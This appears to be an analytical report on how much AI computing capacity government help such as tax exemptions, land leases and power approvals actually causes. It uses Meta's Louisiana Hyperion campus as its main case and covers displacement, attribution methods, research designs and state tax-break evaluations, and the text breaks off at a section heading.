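# How Much AI Compute Exists Because Governments Helped Private Builders

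## What governments do for AI data centers and what it means to cause extra compute

Private companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centers, the large halls of specialized chips that train and run AI systems, and governments help them. A state may waive taxes, lease out land or approve a power plant, and a national government may guarantee loans or promise to buy computing services. Facilitation means any such help short of a government building and owning the data center itself. Compute means the computing capacity available for AI. The amount of help governments have given doesn't show how much compute exists because of it, since companies might have built much of that compute anyway.

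Meta is building a data center campus named Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Riegel (2025), in *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center*, reconstructed the deal from interviews with 12 people who took part. In February 2024, Meta's representatives told Governor Jeff Landry's circle that they liked a state-owned site in the parish, but that the project was a "non-starter" unless Louisiana exempted the company's servers and equipment from sales tax. Louisiana had no such exemption, and legislators could not take up tax exemptions that session. Landry's allies rewrote a pending rural broadband bill so that it gave a rebate on data center equipment instead, and legislators turned the rebate into an exemption in a special session that November. The state leased Meta the land because the law barred a sale without public bidding. Officials arranged a payment in place of property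 tax, and the local utility, Entergy, asked regulators to approve three gas plants costing $3.2 billion. Meta announced the project in December 2024.

Meta probably would not have built in Richland Parish without the state's help. The state bought the farmland in 2006, hoping to attract a Toyota factory, and failed to fill it for nearly two decades. Louisiana Economic Development, the state's investment agency, says Meta needed plentiful electricity, a big piece of land and the tax exemption. But Meta was looking at sites across the South, and Riegel notes that Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas had already created similar incentives. If Louisiana had refused to help, the parish could have lost the whole project, but Meta could have built it in another state with a delay of a few months or none.

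The word "non-starter" also came from the party that stood to gain from the exemption. *Meta’s $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion* (Angelo, 2026) reports an estimate that the exemption is worth about $3.3 billion, based on a combined state and local tax rate of 9.56 percent on roughly $35 billion of chips. When Meta publicly explained its choice in Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, it praised the infrastructure, grid, business climate and community partners but did not mention the exemption.

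The counterfactual is what companies would have built, and where and when, without a given government measure. Additional compute is capacity that exists at a given date but would not have existed at that date in the counterfactual. Both depend on which measures we imagine removing. If only Louisiana dropped its exemption, Meta could go to Texas, but if all the states that give such breaks (at least 36, according to Angelo) dropped them together, Meta would have nowhere cheaper in the country to go, and the effect on compute would depend on whether it built less. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, compares proposals with "business as usual", which means current arrangements continuing, including help from other governments.

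### What a data center needs, and which help touches it

A builder has to bring seven things together at one site, and governments can do something about each.

- Chips, with the servers and networking around them. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research group that tracks these sites, puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. Sales tax exemptions and relief from tariffs lower that bill.
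- Land and a building. Louisiana had a certified industrial site ready to lease, and the US Department of Energy has offered parcels of its own.
- Electricity. State regulators approve new power plants. Yau, Haugen and colleagues (2026), in *AI First*, a critical inventory of federal help, add that Washington has pressed old coal, oil and gas plants to delay retirement and has gone easy on backup generators.
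- A grid connection, meaning a substation, transmission lines and a place in the utility's queue. Governments can reorder the queue or let in early those data centers that agree to cut their demand when the grid is tight.
- Permits for building, water and air pollution (diesel backup generators normally require the last of these), along with zoning. Help here means faster review, or weaker review.
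- Money. Governments offer property tax abatements, faster write-offs against income tax, and loan guarantees, which are promises to repay a lender if the borrower defaults and which lower the borrower's interest rate.
- Customers. A government can buy AI services itself or sign an offtake agreement, a commitment to buy a project's output in advance, which the builder can show to lenders.

A public announcement, such as the White House launch of the Stargate project in January 2025, provides none of the seven directly, though it may make lenders and permit offices more willing to approve projects.

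Some of these forms of help are worth much more to a builder than others. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled a hypothetical 100-megawatt US data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost it $338 million. Opening three months late would cost $178 million, and opening a year late about $550 million, mainly because the site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A typical package of state tax breaks is therefore worth about as much to the builder as opening half a year sooner. The model relies on public data and many assumptions that the paper calls contestable, so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar figures. The results suggest that an official who can speed up a permit or shorten a grid queue has more influence over when capacity appears than one who can only waive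 a tax.

Money is the largest builders' least pressing need. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, including over $210 billion in the third quarter. A wider count by TrendForce, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, reaches $957 billion for nine American and Chinese firms. Fitzgerald also reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A tax break does little for a company that, like Microsoft, has the cash but cannot spend it on time.

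### Gigawatts, chips and operations

Companies and officials usually state the size of a data center in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). The figure may refer to IT power, which reaches the computing equipment, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that peak total power is 1.2 times IT power for giants such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for other builders.

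A site's power supply limits how much equipment it can run, and the chips determine how much computation that equipment performs. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match their performance, counting one H100 as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. A gigawatt supports more compute as chips improve. In January 2026 the world's stock was over 15 million H100-equivalents drawing over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 1.5 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the Louisiana campus will have 4.1 million H100-equivalents on 1.63 gigawatts of IT power in early 2028, or about 2.5 million per gigawatt.

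Hyperion also shows that announced capacity can far exceed operating capacity. In July 2026 Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* put the campus's IT capacity at 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's entry, updated that September, lists it at zero because the buildings were still under construction, so none of the 5 gigawatts can yet be credited to Louisiana's exemption as existing capacity. Epoch projects 1.63 gigawatts for 2028 and has so far found "no concrete evidence" that the full 5 gigawatts will be located at this site alone. Figures for the first phase also vary with what is measured: 2,262 megawatts of gas turbines, 1,800 megawatts of load requested from the grid, and 1,632 megawatts for the computers.

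To determine what is operating, Epoch AI buys satellite images, looks for finished roofs, substations and cooling units, and estimates IT power from the number and size of the fans. It estimates that this method gives a figure within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Plans can also slip, which may be visible only in later images. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. No one can yet calculate the world total by adding up known sites. The 13 large US data centers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, and by December 3, 2026 the group put its coverage at 46 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

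### Five things help can do to a project

Government help can create a data center project, make it happen sooner, enlarge it, or move it from elsewhere. One measure can have several of these effects. Help can also change nothing about the project, in which case the firm simply keeps the benefit.

Government help creates extra compute only if the project would not go ahead without it and the company would not have spent the money on other compute. That is hard to believe of Meta, which expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, but easier to believe of a smaller builder that depends on a single lender.

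Acceleration, or bringing a project forward, is more plausible for the giants, because governments control several of the slowest steps. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a typical wait of 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 months in Germany, where the grid is badly congested. Acceleration adds compute only temporarily. If help opens a 1.6-gigawatt campus one year early, there are 1.6 extra gigawatts during that year and none afterwards, unless the early revenue pays for more building. A campus that opened later might even end up with more compute, because it would have newer chips.

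A tax exemption can enlarge a project by making it cheaper to build. On Epoch AI's cost figures, a 9.56 percent tax on servers and networks would add about $2.5 billion to each $38 billion gigawatt, so a company with a fixed budget could build about 6.5 percent more capacity with the exemption than without it. A company limited by power or chips would build the same amount and keep the savings. Meta's commitment in Louisiana grew fivefold in under two years, and the state agency's secretary, Susan Bourgeois, credits the state's speed and business environment. But Meta's spending was rising everywhere over the same period, so we can't tell from the growth alone how much the state contributed.

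There is better evidence that incentives move projects. Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026) describes tax incentives as a key factor in where large US operators build or expand, and the Louisiana negotiations fit that description closely. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that monitors subsidies, told Angelo that the industry "doesn't need any public investments or support". On that view, most of the money goes to companies without changing their projects.

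### Whose total

Moving a data center adds compute in one place and removes it from another, so the same government measure can have a large effect on compute in one area and no effect in a larger area that includes both places. The table shows this for a 1.6-gigawatt campus in Richland Parish. The scenarios are illustrations, with no claim about which is true. Each figure is the additional compute, in gigawatts, that government help would have caused as of the day the campus opens.

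| What would have happened without the help | Parish | Louisiana | United States | World | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta builds the same campus in Texas, on the same date | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta builds it in Canada, on the same date | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta builds nothing, and another US firm installs the chips | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Meta opens in the parish a year late, and the chips sit idle | 1.6, for a year | 1.6, for a year | 1.6, for a year | 1.6, for a year | 1.6, for a year |
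| Meta builds nothing, and nobody makes the chips | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Meta builds the same campus in the parish, on the same date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row in which another firm installs the chips describes displacement, the loss of capacity elsewhere because an assisted project took the inputs. *The Green Book 2026* describes the same effect for a government loan, where the business that receives it hires workers and occupies premises that other, perhaps more productive, firms might have used. The manual tells British officials to count effects on the whole of UK society and asks those with a local proposal to consider other parts of the country too, but American governors have no such instruction.

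National strategists measure AI compute by country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 percent in the European Union. They say they want to change where data centers are built and see no need to speed up the overall buildout. By their measure, a campus that moves from the Gulf to Texas is a success, though it adds nothing to the world's compute. The total for one developer also matters, because a company trains its largest models on the compute it controls. Government help that moves chips from one firm to another can therefore change what the leading firm can train without changing the world total.

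### Who wants the answer

Forecasters of AI progress need to know the world's total compute, or the leading developer's, by date, because many timeline models, which predict when AI will reach a stated level of capability, take compute as an input. A project that only moved from one state to another doesn't matter for their forecasts.

State auditors need the figure for their own state, and the sums are large. Angelo reports that Virginia forgoes $1.9 billion a year on data centers and Georgia $2.6 billion. Estimates of the effect of such incentives differ widely. TIME contrasts a 2022 University of Georgia evaluation, which attributed 90 percent of the state's data center activity to its incentive, with a 2018 paper by the economist Timothy Bartik, which found that incentives of all kinds decide 2 to 25 percent of firms' location choices.

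Supporters and critics of the subsidies also want the number, but each camp is divided over whether it should be large or small. Louisiana's officials say their help won the project. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* defends the exemptions without relying on any such effect, arguing that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax and that data centers get the same treatment. Among the critics, Tarczynska calls the subsidies wasteful because the industry would grow without them. Yau and colleagues object to the boom for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that political decisions, including subsidies, tax rates and deregulation, produced it.

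## The arithmetic of separating caused from uncaused capacity

For a single project, additional compute can be written as a subtraction:

A(t) = K₁(t) − K₀(t)

K₁ is the capacity the builder has running at date t, and K₀ is the capacity it would have had without government help. Outsiders can usually work out K₁, but nobody can observe K₀, so every estimate of additional compute relies on a guess at K₀.

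Gains that last for different lengths of time can be compared in gigawatt-years (one gigawatt running for one year). A faster permit that opens a 1-gigawatt site nine months early adds 0.75 gigawatt-years but no permanent capacity. If a tax exemption instead leads the builder to open the site on its original date at 1.2 gigawatts, the extra 0.2 gigawatts add up to 1 gigawatt-year over five years, more than the permit added. The permit is still better for someone who cares about the next nine months.

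Better chips can cancel the gain from an early start. If waiting nine months would have let the builder install chips that do 20 percent more computation per gigawatt (an assumed figure), the early site is ahead by its full capacity for nine months, then behind by 20 percent of that capacity until the builder replaces its chips. After 3.75 years of running behind, it has lost everything it gained. Yau and colleagues put the working life of heavily used AI chips at two to six years, so an early start could raise or lower the total computation done.

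British officials have long done this kind of sum for housing and business parks. The third edition of the *Additionality Guide* (2008), from the public regeneration agency English Partnerships, counts activity as additional if public help made it happen at all, on a larger scale, earlier, or in a chosen area. The government has since withdrawn the guide, but its arithmetic still holds. In one example, a town grows from 8,000 jobs to 20,000 in the ten years after a public project begins, a rise of 12,000. If the town would have reached 15,000 anyway, the project caused only 5,000 of those jobs. If the town would have shrunk to 5,000, the project caused 15,000. Data centers resemble the town that would have grown anyway. Companies were expanding nearly everywhere, so most of the capacity that appears after a new measure may have been built without it.

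### From gross capacity to net

For a group of assisted projects, or for one whose counterfactual is uncertain, the usual shortcut is

net addition = capacity × but-for share × (1 − displacement)

The but-for share is the fraction of assisted capacity that would not have been built in that place without the assistance. For a single site, this share is a probability, so the calculation gives an expected value. Displacement is the fraction of that extra capacity that other sites lose.

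If a 2-gigawatt site has a but-for share of 0.3 and displacement of 0.8, the help caused 0.6 gigawatts at the site in expectation. Other sites lost 80 percent of that amount, so the net addition is 0.12 gigawatts, or 6 percent of what the governor announced. The table gives the net addition, in gigawatts, for the same site under other values.

| But-for share | No displacement | Displacement 0.5 | Displacement 0.8 | Displacement 0.9 |
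|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The largest figure is ninety times the smallest. An analyst who can choose both inputs can defend almost any conclusion, and evidence on only one of them doesn't narrow the range enough. Even if the but-for share were firmly established at 0.3, the estimate could still be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.6 gigawatts.

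The shortcut comes from a longer formula in the British guide:

AI = [GI × (1 − L) × (1 − Dp) × (1 − S) × M] − [GI\* × (1 − L\*) × (1 − Dp\*) × (1 − S\*) × M\*]

AI here stands for additional impact and GI for gross impact. L is leakage, the share of the benefit that goes to people outside the target group. Dp is displacement. S is substitution, where a firm swaps one activity for a similar one to qualify for help. M is a multiplier for knock-on activity. The starred terms are the same quantities without the help. The formula reduces to the short one when leakage and substitution are zero, the multiplier is one, and the displacement rate is the same with and without the help.

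Using the same displacement rate with and without help can produce a large error. Suppose that without help the builder of the 2-gigawatt site would have competed slightly less for chips, so that displacement would have been 0.75 instead of 0.8. With help, the site adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 gigawatts net. Without help, the expected site is 1.4 gigawatts and adds 1.4 × 0.25 = 0.35. The help therefore caused 0.05 gigawatts, less than half of the 0.12 gigawatts calculated with a single rate of 0.8.

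Displacement also rises with the size of the area under study. The guide reports an evaluation of City Challenge, a British program to regenerate run-down districts. Displacement from its development projects was 17 percent within the target area, 38 percent across the surrounding local authority district, 71 percent across the county and 91 percent across the United Kingdom. If those rates applied to the 2-gigawatt site with a but-for share of 0.3, the net addition would shrink from 0.50 gigawatts locally to 0.05 nationally. The percentages should not be carried over to data centers, but the reason for the high national figures is relevant. According to a footnote, the program was meant mainly to redistribute activity, not to remove major constraints on supply. A tax break that draws a campus across a state line also redistributes activity. A new transmission line in a region short of power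 removes a constraint, so its displacement should be lower.

Analysts can easily subtract relocation twice. If Louisiana wins a campus that would otherwise have gone to Texas, the but-for share for Louisiana is 1 and displacement for the United States is 1, so the national addition is zero. An analyst could instead use a national but-for share, which is the chance that nobody would have built the campus anywhere in the country without government help. That share already excludes the move from Texas, so the analyst should not subtract it again as displacement.

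*The Green Book 2026* sets displacement for jobs at 100 percent by default. British officials must assume that every worker a project hires has left another job, because the country has a more or less fixed number of workers. A department's chief economist must approve any exception. The supply of chips is also more or less fixed in a year when chip factories are sold out, so full displacement seems a sensible starting point for any help that doesn't increase that supply.

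Displacement can also be negative. *The Additionality of Housing Supply Interventions*, a British study, describes how assisted housing can lower local prices and put off other builders, or make an area more attractive, raise prices and draw builders in. Similarly, an assisted data center might lower the rent for computing, or it might bring a substation and a trained workforce that its neighbors can use.

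### When one shortage sets the total

For data centers, the displacement rate depends mostly on what is in short supply. The simplest way to model this treats the inputs as parts of a kit:

total capacity = the minimum of (chips, powered sites, money)

Each input is measured by the gigawatts of compute it could support. Suppose that in some year there are chips for 10 gigawatts, powered sites for 9 and money for 15. Sites are the binding constraint, so companies can build 9. If governments open sites for 2 more gigawatts, companies can build 10 before chips run out, so the new sites add 1 gigawatt of compute. If companies had already had sites for 11, the same 2 gigawatts of sites would have added none. In the earlier formula, displacement is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, even if builders would never have developed the assisted sites on their own. A loan guarantee would add nothing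 in either case, because there is already enough money for 15 gigawatts.

A measure's value therefore depends on facts that officials do not control and may not know. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, blamed the shortage on chips rather than power. Yau and colleagues, however, call access to electricity the main obstacle. A forecaster who gives each of the two cases above a 50 percent chance should expect half a gigawatt from the two gigawatts of sites.

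National totals can hide shortages at individual companies. Suppose company A has chips for 6 gigawatts and sites for 4, while company B has chips for 4 and sites for 5. Together they have chips for 10 and sites for 9, as before, but they can run only 8 gigawatts because A is short of sites and B is short of chips. Another 2 gigawatts of sites would add 2 gigawatts of running capacity if A got them and none if B did. If B can rent its spare gigawatt of sites to A, the companies can run 9 without government help. Companies do a lot of this renting through cloud contracts and leases, so the national minimum is a fair approximation, but it is less accurate when they hoard chips or sites.

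Builders can also replace one input with another, which makes the minimum less strict. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) describes how the chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for buildings that telecom and colocation firms already run, because new AI data centers take too long to build. If such racks could absorb 0.4 gigawatts of the chips that lack a site, companies would reach 9.4 gigawatts without help, and the government's two gigawatts of sites would add 0.6 instead of 1. Help with the scarcest input adds less capacity when builders can partly work around the shortage.

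It also gives some value to government help with inputs that are not scarce. With chips for 10 gigawatts and sites for 11, extra sites add nothing in the strict model. But the owners of empty sites may bid more for chips, and chipmakers may respond by taking factory capacity from other customers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that if smartphone makers gave up 5 percent of their 2026 allocation of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), TSMC could make about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Giving up 25 percent would allow about 700,000. But each processor also needs memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic into one unit, so the scarcest input again limits output. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers that don't exist.

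Bidding helps less when AI already uses most of an input. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid makers of phones and PCs. The same four designers took nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, which left almost no other buyers to outbid. Memory makers can still convert ordinary memory lines to high-bandwidth memory, but that leaves less ordinary memory for other buyers. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) links a jump in the price of graphics processors to tight memory supply.

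Power supply responds to demand too, though more slowly. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) finds that a 2.7-fold increase in data center floor area is associated with about 3 megawatts of newly added generating capacity, or 2.2 megawatts when the increase came a year earlier. The paper notes that builders may have chosen places where they expected new power plants. Even if the whole association is causal, 3 megawatts is only 0.3% of what a one-gigawatt campus draws. The result supports the idea that new generating capacity follows data centers, but not that enough of it arrives on time.

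### Two measures, one campus

Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana campus, needed both a tax exemption and new gas plants. Suppose Meta would have built nothing in the parish if either had been missing. Without the exemption, the parish would lose all 1.6 gigawatts of the campus's capacity, and it would lose the same 1.6 without approval of the plants. Crediting each measure with the capacity that depended on it gives a total of 3.2 gigawatts, twice the capacity of the campus.

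Both statements are true, but adding them overcounts the capacity. This is an easy mistake to make when the legislature reports on the exemption and the utility regulator reports on the plants. The opposite mistake arises when either of two measures would have been enough. If a builder needed either a loan guarantee or a federal purchase contract and got both, taking away one changes nothing. Each measure is then credited with no capacity, even though together they caused the whole site.

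In the minimum model, two national programs can jointly cause capacity that neither would cause alone. Suppose a country has chips for 10 gigawatts and sites for 10. A subsidy that yields chips for two more gigawatts adds no capacity by itself, and neither does one that yields sites for two more, but together they add two gigawatts. An evaluator of either program could therefore honestly report zero or two gigawatts, depending on whether they assumed the other program went ahead.

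The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such totals in 1953. His method calculates how much each measure adds when it arrives, for every possible order of arrival, and averages the results for each measure. At Hyperion, whichever of the exemption and the gas plants comes first adds nothing and the second adds 1.6, so each averages 0.8. Where either of two measures was enough, the first to arrive gets all the credit, and the average is again half each. The shares always sum to the true total, which avoids double counting.

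But the Shapley value doesn't help in deciding which measure to repeal. It assigns each measure 0.8 gigawatts in both situations, although the parish would lose 1.6 gigawatts by dropping one if Meta needs both, and nothing if either one would be enough. The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the measures. Entergy asked for three gas plants. If each plant was necessary and counts as a separate measure, the exemption's share falls from 0.8 to 0.4, although the facts are the same. If Meta's own decision to invest is listed beside the exemption and a single power approval, each gets 0.53 and the government's part falls to 1.07. The method also needs a capacity figure for every combination of measures. Seven measures make 128 combinations, and we can observe only one of them.

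*The Green Book 2026* rejects such division. It gives the example of a new railway made up of stations, track and signals, and says that assigning the signals a share of the benefits is neither credible nor useful, because the parts deliver those benefits only together. That seems right for estimating how much compute governments have caused in total, which requires only the effect of the whole package. A legislature deciding whether to keep one exemption, however, needs to estimate the loss from dropping that exemption while everything else stays in place.

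### Which government decisions to take away

To estimate a whole package, researchers must decide what belongs in it, and they disagree sharply. Yau and colleagues take the widest view, counting even regulation that governments never adopted among the political decisions behind the buildout. Most evaluations are much narrower. *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik 2018), a review of 30 studies, covers only tax breaks and grants that states and localities give to individual firms.

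There are good reasons to take the wide view. Builders respond to the whole policy environment, and a general rule can be worth more to them than a special deal. The federal tax code lets any company write off the full cost of servers immediately, which a study of special deals would miss. Backup generators and old coal plants run because regulators allow it. Companies would have built far less if governments had refused these things, which makes government policy a but-for cause of the difference.

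It is hard to specify what would have happened without the government's help. Yau and colleagues compare the 2025 federal income tax of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta with what the companies would have paid at three different rates. The companies paid $49.7 billion less than they would have at the full current rate of 21 percent, $93 billion less than at the 35 percent rate that applied before 2018, and over $145 billion less than at the 52 percent rate of the 1950s. The government's help therefore appears about three times as large when measured against the 1950s rate as against the current one. The comparison also holds profits constant, though companies facing a 52 percent rate would have behaved differently.

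At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, tax savings of $49.7 billion would pay for about 1.3 gigawatts, $93 billion for 2.4 and $145 billion for 3.8, if the companies put every dollar saved into data centers and could get the chips, sites and power. If something other than money limited construction, the cash itself added no capacity that year. Lower tax rates can also make more projects worth building, so these figures are not a strict ceiling, but they don't come close to showing that tax policy produced the whole boom. The inventory by Yau and colleagues values most other measures in dollars, often only to the nearest power of ten, and those values don't show how many gigawatts the measures caused.

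"Absence of regulation" is even harder to use as a baseline, because governments could have adopted any number of rules and did not. If every such omission counts as help, the but-for share approaches 1 for data centers, but also for bakeries and car washes, so it no longer measures anything specific to AI policy. We can, however, estimate the effect of a specific omission, for example how many fewer gigawatts of capacity would be running if regulators had applied the ordinary air-pollution rules to backup generators.

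The narrow view passes that test, since a grant or an exemption has a date and an obvious alternative. But an evaluation of one state's exemption normally assumes the other states keep theirs, so a campus that would otherwise have gone to a neighboring state counts as no national gain. Adding up 36 such evaluations gives a national effect of zero by construction, even if the exemptions together made companies build more. The loan and the purchase contract posed the same problem. The narrow view also depends on a disputed line between special and normal treatment. If states normally exempt business equipment from sales tax, as the National Taxpayers Union argues, Louisiana's exemption only removed an anomaly, and an evaluator should not count it as help.

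In a policy note on sustainable investment, Breitenfellner and Gohm (2025) relay the criticism that buyers of carbon offsets demand strict proof that a project would not have happened without their money, while governments that subsidize green investment tend to dismiss the same problem as "windfalls". The criticism also applies to the data center debate, where neither side has offered equally strict proof of what would have been built without government help.

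The most useful baseline for a national total lies between the two views. It removes a named list of measures at all levels of government together, starting from a stated date, and leaves general law and general tax rates unchanged. It must also let companies adapt, as "business as usual" does in the British manual, where firms go on pursuing their aims by other means. Without Louisiana's exemption, Meta would still have been looking for somewhere to build. Critics who think general tax rates belong on the list can add them and show how much the total changes.

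### What each research design has to assume

A researcher has to put something in the place of K₀, and each of the common designs does this differently.

The crudest method compares capacity before and after the measure. It works only if capacity would otherwise have stayed the same, which is unrealistic for AI. A better method extends the earlier trend and compares the outcome with that forecast. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) shows that forecasts need no unaffected comparison group, so they can recover a policy's total effect, including displacement, even if the policy touched every place in the data. But the researcher must assume that the trend was stable and predictable, which Celli and colleagues consider hard to sustain over long periods. When growth is this fast, it is hard even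 over short ones. Suppose a country has 10 gigawatts of capacity, which would have grown by 70 percent in a year without any new measure. A researcher who forecast 60 percent growth would credit the measure with one gigawatt that it did not cause.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that got the measure with the change in places that did not. It recovers the effect on the assisted places if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the measure (parallel trends), nobody reacted before the measure began (no anticipation), and the measure did not affect the comparison places (no interference). All three assumptions are doubtful for data center policy. Louisiana wrote its exemption because Meta was already in talks with the state, so the state was probably about to diverge from its neighbors whatever the legislature did. Companies also plan around tax laws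 long before they take effect.

Interference does the most damage because displacement from the comparison group raises the estimate when it should lower it. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) proves that when the policy may affect the comparison group, difference-in-differences gives τ₁ − τ₀, the effect on the assisted places minus the effect on the others, and cannot separate the two. Suppose an assisted state wins a 1.6-gigawatt campus from an unassisted one. The winner is up 1.6 gigawatts and the loser is down 1.6, so the estimate is 3.2 gigawatts even though the national effect is zero. The estimate would be the same if the assisted state had gained 3.2 gigawatts at nobody's expense.

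A partial remedy is to use comparison places too far away for the policy to affect them. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that researchers can recover the total effect if spillovers stay local. That assumption may be reasonable for construction workers or a regional grid, but not for chips, which a company can send to Texas or Norway, or for a site search that covers half the country.

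Synthetic control replaces the comparison group with a weighted blend of other places, chosen to match the assisted state's history before the policy. The researcher assumes that the blend would have kept matching the state without the policy, and that the policy did not affect the places in the blend. Some states can't be matched. For example, no blend of smaller markets can equal Virginia's capacity. At least 36 states give data centers tax breaks, which leaves at most 14 for an untreated blend, and any of those may have lost projects to the 36. A single campus can also double a small state's capacity, so chance could produce a large gap between a state and its blend.

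A chronology examines one project at a time. The researcher dates each step (land bought, turbines ordered, permit granted, help announced) and counts whatever the builder had committed to before the help as part of K₀. This assumes that the builder would have finished what it started and did not start early because it expected help. It also requires honest evidence about motives. In the City Challenge evaluation, managers of development schemes estimated that 40 percent of the activity would have happened anyway, while beneficiaries estimated 16 percent, which implies but-for shares of 0.60 and 0.84. A good chronology can establish whether help created a project or sped it up, and by how many months, but it cannot measure displacement because it does not cover the sites that lost out.

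The natural way to measure acceleration is to compare matched sites. The researcher pairs an assisted site with an unassisted one of similar size, builder, region and starting date, and attributes any difference in completion time to the help. This assumes that the two sites are alike in everything else that affects speed, including things outsiders rarely see, such as a place in the queue for transformers. The assumption fails if officials help the sites most likely to succeed, or if the paired sites compete with each other. Suppose that two 1-gigawatt sites need the same transformer, and a government order sends it to the assisted site, which opens six months early while the other opens six months late. The researcher would find a gap of twelve months and credit the order with a gigawatt-year, even though it added nothing across the two sites together.

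## Evaluations of state tax breaks for data centers

State evaluators have credited tax exemptions with between 24 and 90 percent of a state's data center activity. Much of this spread comes from their different estimation methods. Each estimate measures the gain to one state, which can be far larger than the gain to the country.

### Bartik's review and a scale for larger incentives

A useful benchmark is Bartik's 2018 review, which draws on 34 estimates and finds that state and local incentives change a firm's decision to locate, expand or stay in 2 to 25 percent of cases. The Upjohn Institute, which published the review, gives the median estimate as 12.7 percent in its summary, *How effective are local economic development incentives*. The average incentive package is worth slightly more than it costs at that share, but less than it costs at a lower estimate of 3.4 percent.

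Bartik warns that many of the underlying studies tend to overestimate the share. The range also describes only typical incentives. A data center exemption can be much larger relative to a company's costs, and a larger incentive should change more decisions. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), therefore used a scale that it attributes to Bartik. The evaluator divides the incentive's total value by the recipients' operating costs over 20 years, then reads off the share of activity that an incentive of that size should induce, based on evidence from across the country. The scale does not account for power, land, fiber or other factors that might determine where a company builds.

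### How Virginia arrived at 90 percent

JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) evaluates a sales tax exemption that Virginia broadened in 2010. University of Virginia economists did the analysis. Data centers using the exemption saved about $400 million between fiscal years 2010 and 2017. The evaluators estimated that it was worth 21 percent of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years. On the scale relating an incentive's size to the activity it induces, an incentive that large induces "up to 90 percent" of the activity. If the scale were a straight line, an incentive would induce about 4.3 percent of activity for each 1 percent of costs it covered, and Bartik's range of 2 to 25 percent would correspond to incentives worth roughly 0.5 to 6 percent of costs.

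Virginia's exemption is a much smaller share of data centers' costs when equipment is included. If $400 million is 21 percent of operating costs, those costs were about $1.9 billion over 20 years. But JLARC also puts the exemption's cost at $33 per $1,000 of capital investment, which implies that the same data centers had invested about $12 billion. The operating costs must therefore exclude most of the equipment that the companies bought tax-free. Adding the $12 billion reduces the incentive from 21 percent of costs to about 2.9 percent, and the straight line then gives a but-for share of about 12 percent, close to the median in Bartik's review.

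That recalculation is rough because the tax savings and the investment cover eight years while the operating costs cover twenty, and the real scale may not be linear. Still, a company choosing a site considers its total costs, and most of a data center's costs are for equipment. A scale that divides the incentive by operating costs alone will therefore exaggerate its effect on data centers.

The evaluators acknowledged that the estimate is based only on costs and that nobody can verify executives' motives. They still used the full 90 percent to estimate the effects on jobs and state GDP. They also found that investment rose after Virginia opened the exemption to tenants of shared data centers, and again after it moved the expiry date to 2035. They called this pattern only suggestive, because cloud computing was growing steadily over the same years.

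### What companies tell evaluators

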